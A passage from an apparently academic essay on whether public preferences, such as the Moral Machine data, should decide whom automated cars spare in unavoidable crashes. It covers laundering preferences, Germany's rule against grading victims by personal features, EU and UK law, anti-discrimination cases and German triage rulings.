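John Harsanyi's "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) makes a narrower exclusion, rejecting only antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that a utilitarian counts other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Applying this test requires knowing people's motives, which the clicks do not record. A visitor who saved the executive instead of the homeless person may have admired executives or despised the homeless. The preference for women would probably pass, because it need not involve ill will towards men, but the man still has his complaint.

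As Paulo and colleagues summarise his case, Harris (2020) argues in *The Immoral Machine* that people cannot settle a moral question by voting, any more than they can make the earth flat by preferring it that way. He thinks a society's public morality grows slowly out of its history, art and experience, and has little to do with hasty answers to something like a computer game. He also accuses the experimenters of ignoring the law. English law did not excuse two shipwrecked sailors who killed a cabin boy to survive, so he sees no reason to assume that a car may kill one innocent person to save others.

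Paulo and colleagues answer that democracies can change their laws within constitutional limits, and that regulating a foreseeable kind of accident is different from judging a desperate sailor. They add that majorities can be wrong, but so can moral philosophers. Harris is right that a preference needs reasons behind it, and Savulescu (2025) agrees in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*. That doesn't make surveys useless. Harris's objection also applies only partly to the Moral Machine's creators, who do not want the answers coded into cars. It applies better to the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, which would use the average of the crowd's weights to pick the victim whenever no law covers the case.

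### Laundering preferences

If some preferences should not count, a society can exclude them before combining the rest, or it can overrule the resulting decision, as a constitutional court does when it strikes down a law that a majority voted for. Robert Goodin defends the first approach in his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences", partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may wish he did not want cigarettes, and a voter may be ashamed of a prejudice and keep it out of her public decisions.

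The slider data on status fit this idea well. Visitors tended to save the executive, but when they saw what their choices implied, the most common response was to treat both sides equally. An engineer can therefore drop the status preference without declaring the visitors prejudiced, because she is following their own revised judgment. She could not defend dropping the preference for the young in this way, because the slider responses confirmed it.

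Savulescu and colleagues include laundering in a longer procedure, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts an idea of John Rawls, who thought we justify our moral views by adjusting our judgments about cases and our general principles until they fit together. Rawls's method is usually carried out by one person alone, but here the judgments come from the public.

The procedure begins with a survey. The organisers then check that the answers do not depend on the order or wording of the questions, that the respondents understood the facts and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues mention surveys in which fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90 per cent of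 women who receive that diagnosis do so.

Next, deliberators compare the surviving preferences with the main ethical theories and with relevant principles and guidelines. Citizens' juries can do some of this work before policymakers and specialists take over. A preference gains weight with each theory that supports it. The deliberators dismiss a preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. If some theories support a preference and others do not, Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no set method for deciding, though they suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. The resulting policy then goes through the ordinary democratic process. Once the cars are on the road, someone should audit their decisions.

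Savulescu and colleagues try this with three theories. Utilitarians want the most well-being overall. Contractualists, in the simplified version used here, ask what we would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of the people involved we were. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids trading some people's rights for the good of others.

| Feature | Public preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
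|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Save more | Save more | Save more | Equal chances, on a strict reading | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Sex | Save women | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Rejected |
| Age | Save the young | Save the young | Probably save the young | Irrelevant | Needs more deliberation; perhaps only large differences count |
| Disability | Save the non-disabled | Depends on its effect on well-being | Perhaps relevant if very severe | Irrelevant | Needs more evidence and deliberation |

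The contractualist argument for saving the greater number, which justified sailing to the larger group on the volcanic island, is that nobody knows in advance which group she will be in, so saving the larger one improves everyone's chances. The veil of ignorance gives no reason to favour either sex, because a person who might turn out to be a man or a woman would want an equal chance for each.

The Moral Machine did not include disability, but separate research on intensive care found that participants favoured people without disabilities, even when the disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues point out that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and that disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. If the preference rests on that mistake, it loses its apparent support from utilitarianism. They think permanent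 unconsciousness is arguably different, because the person has so little to gain.

Savulescu has since applied the approach to ventilators in the Covid-19 pandemic. In the scheme he proposed with Dominic Wilkinson, the mandatory first step is to consider how much a ventilator would raise each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. If ten patients have an 80 per cent chance with treatment and ten others have 20 per cent, treating the first group saves eight people and treating the second saves two. They made this step mandatory because they judged saving the greatest number to be the least controversial value, and it had strong support in the Moral Machine data. Later steps, such as a lottery or some weight for age, were optional. Public preference here helps to decide which principle comes first, but does not assign a value to each patient.

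### Who chooses the filter and the theories

An obvious objection is that whoever launders the preferences will impose their own values. Some of the screening is fairly neutral, because people who disagree about age or sex can still agree to discard answers that change with the order of the questions. But Savulescu and colleagues also expect the organisers to make a moral judgment at this early stage, by removing intuitions that obviously fail the later comparison with ethical theories.

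People who think that disability is a mere difference would remove the public's preference for saving people without disabilities as prejudice before the deliberation begins. People who think that some disabilities make life worse would let the preference through and debate its weight. A filter for prejudice cannot be neutral between them, because they disagree about whether this preference is prejudice. The organisers also cannot appeal to the public's second thoughts, as they can with status. Savulescu reports that people in his surveys kept the preference both before and during the pandemic.

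The screening can also be too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine's data as reasonably robust, partly because people gave similar answers to written and pictorial dilemmas. But both versions made respondents favour one side. Support for saving children fell sharply when Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both sides equally, and it was still only 38.8 per cent with the fairer wording. By the procedure's own standard, researchers should collect better data on the preference for the young before comparing it with a theory.

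The choice of theories matters at least as much. Number wins in the table by two theories to one. Savulescu treats the agreement of utilitarianism and contractualism as important support, but the two are not very independent. He and his colleagues cite research in which choices from behind a veil of ignorance closely matched utilitarian ones. This is because a person who might be anyone, and wants the best odds for herself, will usually prefer whatever does the most good in total. Counting both theories therefore partly counts the same reasoning twice. A different contractualist theory, such as Scanlon's, which tests whether any individual could reasonably reject a principle, would need another argument for favouring the greater number.

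Even the agreement among the theories that sex should not count depends on how one reads them. Women live several years longer than men in most countries, so a utilitarian who favours the young for their remaining years has some reason to favour women as well. Savulescu and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that men's and women's lives have broadly equal future value. The assumption is reasonable for policy, but it provides some of the support for excluding sex that they attribute to the agreement between theories.

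Deliberators also risk choosing theories to fit the public's preference. Savulescu considers a thirty-five-year-old and a fifty-year-old who would each live another twenty years if saved. His surveys found strong public support for saving the younger one. Utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer her, since the gain is the same, so he turns to desert and suggests that she deserves more life because she has had less. She may well have the better claim, but comparing the preference with theories is a weak test if deliberators can add a theory whenever the first ones fail to support the public. Savulescu concedes that it is not yet clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way. Fixing the list of theories before seeing the survey results would reduce the risk of choosing them to fit, much as Bigman and Gray registered in advance which participants they would exclude.

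## The German rule against distinguishing people by personal features

Germany asked experts rather than a crowd which personal features a car may use. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which published twenty rules in June 2017. The ninth rule forbids any distinction by personal features in an unavoidable accident, and a version of that ban has been part of German traffic law since 2021.

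### The fourteen members

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the English edition of the report issued by the German transport ministry (BMVI), lists the Commission's members. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Three other lawyers served on it, including Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law who led the working group on unavoidable harm. The other members were two ethicists and philosophers, a Catholic bishop, an expert in technology assessment, two senior figures from computing and engineering, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation.

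Thirteen of the Commission's fourteen members were men, and none of the fourteen represented an organisation for pedestrians, cyclists or disabled people. The Commission met five times, questioned outside experts and rode in test vehicles, but its account of its work mentions no survey of the public. It reasoned mainly from the German constitution, the Basic Law, which is unsurprising given how many members were lawyers.

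### What rule 9 forbids and allows

The first of Rule 9's four sentences prohibits any distinction based on personal features in unavoidable accidents, and lists "age, gender, physical or mental constitution" in brackets. The German original, which the federal government sent to parliament in August 2017 (Bundesregierung, 2017), uses *Qualifizierung* where the English has "distinction". The German word is closer to "grading". A car that recognises a wheelchair user distinguishes her from other pedestrians, but it grades her only if it gives her life more or less weight than theirs.

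The ban applies only once an accident is unavoidable. Under Rule 5, cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, so a car may recognise a child on the pavement and slow down. If it later has to hit either the child or an adult, it must not spare the child because of her age.

The next sentence prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another. The German word, *Aufrechnung*, is also the legal term for setting one debt off against another. Under this ban, saving five people does not cancel the wrong of killing a sixth. Yet the sentence after that accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which seems to weaken the ban.

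Finally, the rule forbids people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. A car passenger is clearly involved and someone sitting on a park bench clearly isn't, but the rule does not define "involved". The Commission describes a car on a hillside road that can either go over a cliff or hit several children playing in the road. It uses the case to show that a programmer would be deciding whether the driver lives, but does not solve it. Elsewhere the Commission denies that car users have a duty to give up their lives for others, but repeats that they must not sacrifice the uninvolved. If the children count as uninvolved, it is hard to see how the car could respect both principles. The moral case for protecting bystanders depends on what makes someone responsible for a danger.

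### Human dignity and the hijacked plane

Section 1.6 of the report defends rule 9. Constitutional states usually weigh one interest against another, but they forbid a few acts, such as torturing prisoners, whatever the consequences. The Commission puts the sacrifice of innocent people in the same class, relying on the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act.

That Act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to kill people with it and nothing else would stop them. The Court struck down the power because the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects for saving others, which violates the human dignity that Article 1 of the Basic Law protects. The passengers would probably have died within minutes anyway, but the Court held that this did not justify killing them, because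 the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. The Commission acknowledges that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute this position, but tells lawmakers to observe it.

It then argues that programming a car is different, because nobody knows who will be in the accident when an engineer writes the software. A program that minimises the number of victims could therefore respect human dignity, provided it reduces every road user's risk equally. Such a program would have been in everyone's interest when it was written, including that of the people it later kills. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone from infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

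The Commission regards every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, even in an emergency, and does not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. However, a manufacturer that has done everything reasonable to prevent such deaths would not be liable. BMVI explains that the law treats the maker of an airbag that kills someone the same way.

If a car is heading for five people and could swerve into someone standing safely on the pavement, the Commission holds that it must not swerve, because nobody is obliged to sacrifice his life for others. If a skidding car will hit either the five or the one, all six are already in danger, and the Commission thinks it reasonable to require the car to kill as few people as possible. Even on this second case, the members could not fully agree, and they asked for more research.

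The argument from unknown victims may also apply to the Aviation Security Act, which the Court struck down. The Act was a general rule too, written before anyone knew who would be on the plane. Any citizen might have been on board or on the ground, and shooting down the plane would presumably have reduced the expected number of deaths. The Court nevertheless dismissed as unrealistic the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down in such an emergency. If the car's program is compatible with dignity because nobody knows who the victims will be when it is written, it is unclear why the Act was not.

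The Commission's defenders can answer that the minister would have had to order the deaths of the people on a particular plane, while the engineer never decides about anyone in particular. The state itself would also have killed the passengers, whereas it only licenses the car. These differences matter legally, but they leave the pedestrian in the car's path no better protected than the passengers were.

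### The people who usually travel alone

The Commission's argument also requires the program to lower everyone's risk equally. Suppose a town has 10,000 people who always walk alone and 10,000 who always walk in groups of five. Over several years, its automated cars get into a hundred emergencies in which they must hit either one lone walker or one group, and everyone they hit dies.

| Invented example | Cars toss a coin | Cars minimise victims |
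|---|---|---|
| Lone walkers killed | 50 (risk 0.5%) | 100 (risk 1%) |
| Group walkers killed | 250 (risk 2.5%) | 0 (risk 0%) |
| Total killed | 300 | 100 |

Minimising victims saves two hundred lives but doubles the risk to lone walkers. Like the southerners on Taurek's volcanic island, lone walkers know in advance that the policy will work against them. A defender could point out that group walkers faced five times the lone walkers' risk under the coin toss, so some shift may be fair. But the policy still doesn't reduce everyone's risk equally, because the lone walkers, who are half the town, get no reduction.

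Real people walk alone on some days and in company on others. Let $q$ be the share of the emergencies involving a given person in which she is in the group. She dies in half of them if a coin toss decides. With the program, she dies whenever she is alone, a share of $1-q$, so it lowers her risk only if $q$ is greater than one half. If everyone mixed at random, $q$ would be five in six, and the program would cut everyone's risk from 50 to about 17 per cent. But if a widower were in the group in only one such emergency in five, his risk would rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

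The Commission could reply that automated cars make the widower safer overall. Suppose human drivers kill ten in a million lone walkers a year, automated cars that toss coins would kill four, and automated cars that minimise victims would kill 4.2. The widower is much safer than he was with human drivers, but he would be safer still if the cars did not have the program that minimises victims, and that is the relevant comparison when deciding whether to install it. The vaccination analogy has a similar weakness. Doctors can exempt a patient they know is allergic to a vaccine, but someone who usually walks alone cannot ask the town's cars for an exemption.

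Taken literally, the Commission's condition rules out almost any program that counts victims. A weaker condition would require only that most people gain and that total deaths fall. It would allow programs to count victims but would still exclude a preference for women, which shifts deaths to men without reducing the total. It is harder to say whether it excludes a preference based on age, because everyone who grows old was once young.

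This seems to me the best argument for the ban on personal features, though the Commission never makes it. The Commission titled section 1.6 "no selection of humans", but there it discusses when some people may die so that more can live, and never separately explains why age or sex should not count.

### Whether wealth, social role and conduct are covered

The features listed in brackets do not include wealth, occupation, race or religion. If the list were complete, a car could favour the rich over the poor or one race over another, which would be absurd under a rule based on equal human dignity. The rule also forbids *any* distinction by personal features, which suggests that the list is open. The German federal government evidently took the bracketed features as examples, since it wrote "age, gender etc." when it summarised the rule for parliament.

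Wealth and social role therefore very probably fall under the ban. A surgeon's profession is a fact about who she is, and sparing her for it would rank her life above a cleaner's. One could perhaps argue for an exception if she were on her way to treat victims of the same accident, but rule 9 doesn't include one.

It is less clear whether the ban covers conduct, because the Commission's examples are all facts about someone's body or mind. The last sentence of rule 9 also requires a distinction between people who are involved in creating the risk and people who are not. If the ban in the first sentence covered all conduct, the rule would contradict itself. A car could therefore perhaps treat a pedestrian who steps out on a red light differently from one on the pavement without breaking the ban. The rule does not settle whether the pedestrian who steps out counts as involved.

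### From rule 9 to section 1e

In its response of August 2017, the German government promised a binding legal framework for programming cars. It named three principles for unavoidable accidents: cars should avoid such situations as far as possible, protecting people should come before protecting property, and grading people by personal features should be forbidden. The list left out the ban on offsetting and the protection of the uninvolved, but the government promised to continue research on dilemmas.

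The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), its bill on autonomous driving, closely followed the three principles. The law took effect in July 2021 and added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. That section requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority. If it must endanger one human life or another, it may not weigh those lives further by personal characteristics. The official online text, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), includes amendments up to May 2026 and still has the bill's exact wording of this clause.

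| | Rule 9 (2017) | Section 1e (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| When the ban applies | Any unavoidable accident | Unavoidable danger to one human life or another |
| What it forbids | Any distinction, or grading, by personal features | Further weighting by personal characteristics |
| Examples of features | Age, gender, physical or mental constitution | None |
| Offsetting victims | Prohibited | Not mentioned |
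| Reducing the number of victims | May be justifiable | A general duty to reduce harm |
| People not involved | Must not be sacrificed | No general rule for accidents |

The statute is broader than rule 9 because it does not list personal features, so nobody can argue that it leaves out wealth. It is also narrower, because the clause in section 1e literally applies only when lives are in danger. If a slow-moving car is about to break the leg of either a young man or an old one, and neither man's life is in danger, rule 9 forbids a choice by age but the clause does not apply. The ban on "further" weighting most naturally means that, once the system has put life above property, it may not go on to rank the lives.

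The number of victims is not a personal characteristic, so section 1e does not forbid a car to hit the smaller of two groups, and the duty to reduce harm may favour this. But parliament cannot set aside the Basic Law with an ordinary statute, so the Aviation Security Act judgment still limits what section 1e can permit. The section also protects uninvolved people when a remote supervisor tells a stranded vehicle how to proceed. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger them or other road users.

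Section 1e covers only vehicles, such as shuttle buses, that drive without a human driver in an approved area. The Act's separate rules for cars whose driver must stay ready to take over do not ban distinguishing people by personal features. The manufacturer of a driverless vehicle must formally declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that it has met the requirements. The owner must store data after accidents and near-accidents, including the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. The Act's list of thirteen data items does not expressly include how the vehicle classified the people around it, so investigators may struggle to tell from the data whether age or sex affected a decision.

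### Too strict, or too vague to program

Awad and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the German ban conflicts with the Moral Machine visitors' strong preference for the young. They thought the government should be ready to explain to the public why cars would not favour children, though they did not ask it to follow the crowd. Savulescu and colleagues leave open whether large differences in age might count, so for them an absolute ban would be premature.

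The case against the ban is stronger when a feature predicts injury. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians at the same speed. The frail one would have a 40 per cent chance of dying, and the robust one a 10 per cent chance. In a hundred such accidents, cars that choose at random would kill twenty-five people on average, and cars that always hit the robust pedestrian would kill ten, so ignoring "physical constitution" would lead to fifteen more deaths. In section 1.6, the Commission mentions accepting injuries in order to avoid deaths as one way of minimising harm, and a car cannot do that well without estimating who would survive.

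If rule 9 forbids only the grading of lives, the car might be allowed to use frailty as evidence of risk, because both lives would still count equally. The English wording bans any distinction, which leaves less room for this. Robust pedestrians could also complain that the policy makes them the target every time, doubling their deaths from five to ten. A car's sensors would also often misjudge who is frail. I therefore think a ban is defensible for now, but its defenders should admit that it could lead to more deaths if the sensors became good enough.

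Engineers may have the opposite complaint, that the ban does not tell them what to do. If a skidding car must hit either a man or a woman, the ban lets it toss a coin or brake and stay on course, although only the coin toss gives each person an equal chance. Awad and colleagues also noted that rule 9 takes no clear position on whether cars should sacrifice the few to spare the many.

The Commission accepted some of this vagueness on purpose. Under rule 8, a genuine choice between lives depends on the particular situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. A human driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may later excuse him because of his circumstances. An engineer cannot turn such a judgment, made in hindsight, into instructions for future accidents. She can, however, leave sex and wealth out of the software without knowing the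 right answer to every dilemma, so the ban is much easier to follow as a limit on inputs than as a complete guide to driving.

It is also unclear when the ban begins to apply. A car passing between a cyclist and a lorry must leave some amount of space on each side, and a difference of a few centimetres shifts a small amount of risk between them. Over millions of journeys, these shifts could affect who dies more often, even though no single journey involved an unavoidable accident.

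### Rules outside Germany

An expert group advising the European Commission took up this problem in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). Its fourteen members made twenty recommendations on safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. They thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. They recommended instead that its behaviour should follow from how it distributes risk all the time, with the aims of improving road safety and making different groups of road users more equal. They also said that cars should adapt to pedestrians and cyclists, who are more exposed to injury, rather than the other way round.

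This approach judges a car by its record over many journeys as well as by what it does in a single crash. It also allows more attention to vulnerability than a strict reading of rule 9 would. A car can give a cyclist extra space because of how she is travelling, without guessing her age or sex. But the recommendations were advisory, and equality between groups of road users still needs a definition. It could mean equal deaths per person, per journey or per kilometre, and each definition would distribute risk differently.

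European Union law has since adopted a ban very similar to the German one. Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a vehicle must endanger one life or another. It also forbids prioritising the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside. Section 1e now allows approval under this regulation as an alternative to the German operating permit, so a manufacturer that chooses the European route is still subject to a ban.

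In 2026 the research service of the German Bundestag described Germany as a pioneer in legislation on automated driving. Other rules are less specific about people's features. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires systems to be free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users, but does not regulate how a system should choose between them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act has no equivalent of rule 9, and a fleet could meet that safety standard on average while favouring women over men in the rare crashes it could not avoid. Anyone in Britain who objected to that would have to rely on the safety principles or on general anti-discrimination law.

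## What anti-discrimination law forbids and permits

Britain's general anti-discrimination law is the Equality Act 2010. A man who objects to automated cars that favour women would have to show that the Act protects people from unequal treatment based on sex, that it covers what the cars do, and that the cars discriminate against him in a way the Act defines. The other side might then be able to justify the discrimination. Laws elsewhere work in much the same way.

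Sex is one of the Act's nine *protected characteristics*, the features on which it forbids or restricts unequal treatment. The man's difficulty is that the Act applies only in certain areas, including work, education, housing and services to the public. It protects people seeking a service from discrimination by the provider, but a pedestrian is not seeking a service from the car's maker. He might have a stronger claim against the government, because the Act also covers public functions, and approving a fleet of cars is probably one.

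He would then have to show discrimination. *Direct discrimination* is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and a good motive is no defence. Eastleigh's council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but in 1990 the House of Lords held that the council had discriminated directly, because he would have swum free if he had been a woman. An engineer who copied a preference for women from a dataset without thinking about men would be in the same position as the council.

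*Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines a company that picks employees who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, the rule puts them at a disadvantage even though it doesn't mention their origin.

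The company can defend its rule by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A court will ask whether the rule serves the aim, whether a less harmful rule would serve it as well, and whether the benefit is worth the harm. British law has no such general defence for direct discrimination by sex or race, only specific exceptions, such as the one that lets a women's refuge hire only women. So if the Act covers the cars, the engineer cannot defend her rule by arguing that it is proportionate.

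A rule can still discriminate even if it was learned from many people's judgments. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a computer program in the 1980s to sort its applicants. The program learned from the staff's earlier admissions decisions, and it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had done so.

### Four lists of protected characteristics

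Article 21 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid discrimination on "any ground such as" those they name, so their lists are open. Britain has a closed list, and the United States has separate statutes for separate fields, each with its own closed list.

| Feature | EU Charter, Article 21 | European Convention, Article 14 | Equality Act 2010 | Main US federal statutes |
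|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Listed | Listed | Listed | Covered at work and in federally funded education and health care |
| Age | Listed | Falls under "other status" | Listed, but open to justification | Covered at work from age 40, and in federally funded programmes with broad exceptions |
| Disability | Listed | Falls under "other status" | Listed | Covered at work, in public services, in businesses open to the public and in federally funded programmes |
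| Wealth | Listed as "property" | Listed as "property" | Absent | Absent |
| Social origin | Listed | Listed | Absent | Absent |
| Fault | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The European lists look broader, but they bind fewer people. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states only when they apply EU law. The Convention binds states, and Article 14 protects people only in matters that fall within the scope of another Convention right. If a state approved a rule about whom cars should kill, the rule would presumably fall within the scope of the right to life, so the man might have a better case in Strasbourg than under the Equality Act.

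American law varies even more by field. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination in hotels, restaurants, employment and federally funded programmes. Of these areas, it forbids sex discrimination only in employment. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A hospital that used sex to break a tie between two patients might therefore violate a federal statute, but it is hard to find one that protects pedestrians from discrimination by a carmaker.

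None of the lists includes fault. In *Clift v. United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the length of a prisoner's sentence could be an "other status", so the consequences of past conduct can sometimes qualify. Unlike a prison sentence, however, crossing the road on a red light does not define someone's legal position for years.

### Why age is easier to justify than sex or race

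Under the Convention, a difference in treatment counts as discrimination only if it has no objective and reasonable justification. The Strasbourg court requires "very weighty reasons" for a difference based on sex, and has held that a difference based decisively on ethnic origin cannot be justified. It has not treated age as strictly. In Britain, age is the only protected characteristic for which the Equality Act provides a general defence to direct discrimination, with the same proportionality test that applies to indirect discrimination. The Act's rules on services do not protect people under eighteen from age discrimination.

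In two 1976 decisions, the US Supreme Court accepted an imprecise generalisation as grounds for treating people differently by age, but rejected a large statistical difference as grounds for doing so by sex. Massachusetts made its state police officers retire at fifty. Robert Murgia, who was in excellent health, sued when he had to retire, but the Court upheld the rule because it was rational to think that fitness declines with age, even if the rule also removed fit officers. In *Craig v. Boren*, the Court considered an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at eighteen and made men wait until twenty-one. In the state's figures, police had arrested 2 per cent of men aged eighteen to twenty for drunk driving, and 0.18 per cent of women. Young men were about eleven times as likely to be arrested, but the Court struck down the law because 98 per cent of them had not been arrested.

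In Murgia's case, the Court gave two reasons for treating age differently. Older people had not faced the kind of hostile treatment that racial minorities had, and old age is a stage that everyone reaches if they live long enough. A rule that favours the young can therefore favour a person at one age and burden them at another, unlike a rule that favours women. Age also often has some connection with what a decision is about, such as the ability to fight fires or the need for a pension.

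Anyone who relies on that connection still has to show it. In *Wolf* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a German state to recruit firefighters only up to the age of thirty, on evidence that few people over forty-five are fit enough to fight fires. Four years later, in *Vital Pérez*, it rejected the same limit for local police in the Spanish city of Oviedo, because much of their work was less demanding and the city could test candidates' fitness directly. Someone who wants a car to spare the young would have to meet a similar standard, and it would not be enough to say that treating people differently by age is easier to justify than treating them differently by sex.

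### The Test-Achats ruling

Suppose an insurer sells one-year life insurance that pays €100,000 on death. Of a thousand men who buy it, ten will die during the year, and of a thousand women, six. If the insurer prices by sex and ignores its costs, each man pays €1,000 and each woman €600. With a single price, everyone pays €800. Pricing by sex reflects a real difference in risk, but it charges the 990 men who survive the year €400 more than each woman because ten other men die.

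A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services banned differences between men and women in premiums and benefits under new insurance contracts, but let member states keep them where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported this. Belgium used the exception for life insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the exception was valid.

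On 1 March 2011, the Court held the exception incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the Charter, which forbid sex discrimination and require equality between women and men. The exception's defenders had argued that equal treatment applies only to people in comparable situations, and that men and women do not present comparable risks. The Court answered that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. The directive was meant to bring in single prices for both sexes, on the premise that men and women were comparable, and an exception with no end date worked against that purpose. The Court gave insurers until 21 December 2012 to adapt.

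This reasoning is narrow because it rests on an inconsistency within one directive. It leaves open whether EU lawmakers could have allowed pricing by sex from the start. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had gone further. She argued that lifespan depends heavily on work, habits and surroundings, and that insurers use sex as a substitute for these factors because it is easy to record. She added that people cannot influence their sex, just as they cannot influence their race, and that sex, unlike age, does not change naturally over a lifetime. Nobody would accept a health insurer that charged by skin colour because skin cancer rates differ, she wrote, and she thought pricing by sex was unacceptable too.

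The ruling matters for crowd verdicts because women's longer life expectancy is also the best utilitarian argument for saving a woman before a man. If good statistics about lifespan cannot justify a difference of a few hundred euros, it would be odd if they could justify choosing who dies. This is an argument by analogy, since the directive does not govern emergencies on the road. The analogy is also limited, because an insurer that stops pricing by sex can spread the cost over everyone, while a coin toss between two pedestrians can spread the risk of death but not the death itself.

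### Germany's triage decisions

Courts have come closest to deciding whom a car should save in disputes over which patient gets the last intensive-care bed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Germany had no law on this, and doctors had only the recommendations of DIVI, the country's association for intensive and emergency care. People with physical impairments feared that doctors would count their disabilities against them and complained that parliament had done nothing to prevent it.

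In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*, an order of 16 December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the Basic Law's ban on disadvantaging anyone because of a disability as covering both direct and indirect discrimination by the state. A law may disadvantage disabled people only if that is indispensable for dealing with circumstances that the disability creates. How someone became disabled makes no difference, so a driver who lost his legs in a crash he caused has the same protection as someone born without legs.

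The ban does not directly bind private actors, and DIVI's recommendations were not law. But the Court held that the state must also protect disabled people from discrimination by others when their lives are at stake and they cannot protect themselves. Parliament had breached this duty, and the Court told it to act as soon as possible.

In the order, the Court approved of DIVI's main criterion, the patient's chance of surviving the acute illness with intensive care, because estimating that chance does not involve judging what a life is worth. It objected to using patients' long-term chances of survival. Disabled people who have a shorter life expectancy, or whom doctors merely assume to have one, would then regularly lose out, and the aim would shift from saving patients to maximising years of life.

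Suppose two patients with pneumonia need the same hospital bed. One is a woman with a muscle disease, who has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the pneumonia and would then live about ten years. The other has a 50 per cent chance and would then live forty. The woman should get the bed if the doctors compare chances of surviving the pneumonia. If they compare expected years of life, she has six and the other patient has twenty, so she dies because of a disease that has little to do with her pneumonia.

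The Court was also uneasy about DIVI's use of a frailty scale. Many disabled people need help with daily life, and a doctor who follows the scale may rate them as frail for that reason alone. The Court did not reject scales altogether, since they help doctors decide quickly and consistently.

The approved criterion can still disadvantage disabled patients. If the muscle disease has weakened the woman's lungs and lowered her chance of survival to 30 per cent, she loses the bed because of her disability. The Court accepts this when the condition actually affects survival of the acute illness. Germany's alliance of disability organisations, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, rejects it in an April 2026 statement, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*. The alliance wants doctors to stop comparing patients' chances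 once several have a real chance of survival. This resembles Waring's threshold for transplants, but the alliance proposes no lottery and leaves open how doctors should then choose. Its proposal could also lead to more deaths. In Savulescu's ventilator example, choosing at random between the patients with an 80 per cent chance and those with a 20 per cent chance would save five people on average instead of eight.

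### Section 5c and its fall

Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes* (2022), let doctors allocate scarce intensive care only by patients' "current and short-term" probability of survival. It forbade disadvantaging anyone, in particular because of disability, frailty, age, ethnic origin, religion or belief, sex or sexual orientation. Doctors could consider other illnesses only if these considerably reduced the chance of surviving the present one. They could not consider quality of life or how long a patient might live afterwards, and they could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another.

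The bill therefore listed forbidden features and permitted only one, the probability of survival. This restriction to one feature excluded more than the list did. Wealth is not on the list, for example, but a doctor still could not have favoured a patient for being rich. The German ban for automated cars mainly specifies what engineers must leave out of a choice between lives, whereas section 5c also specified the only feature doctors could use.

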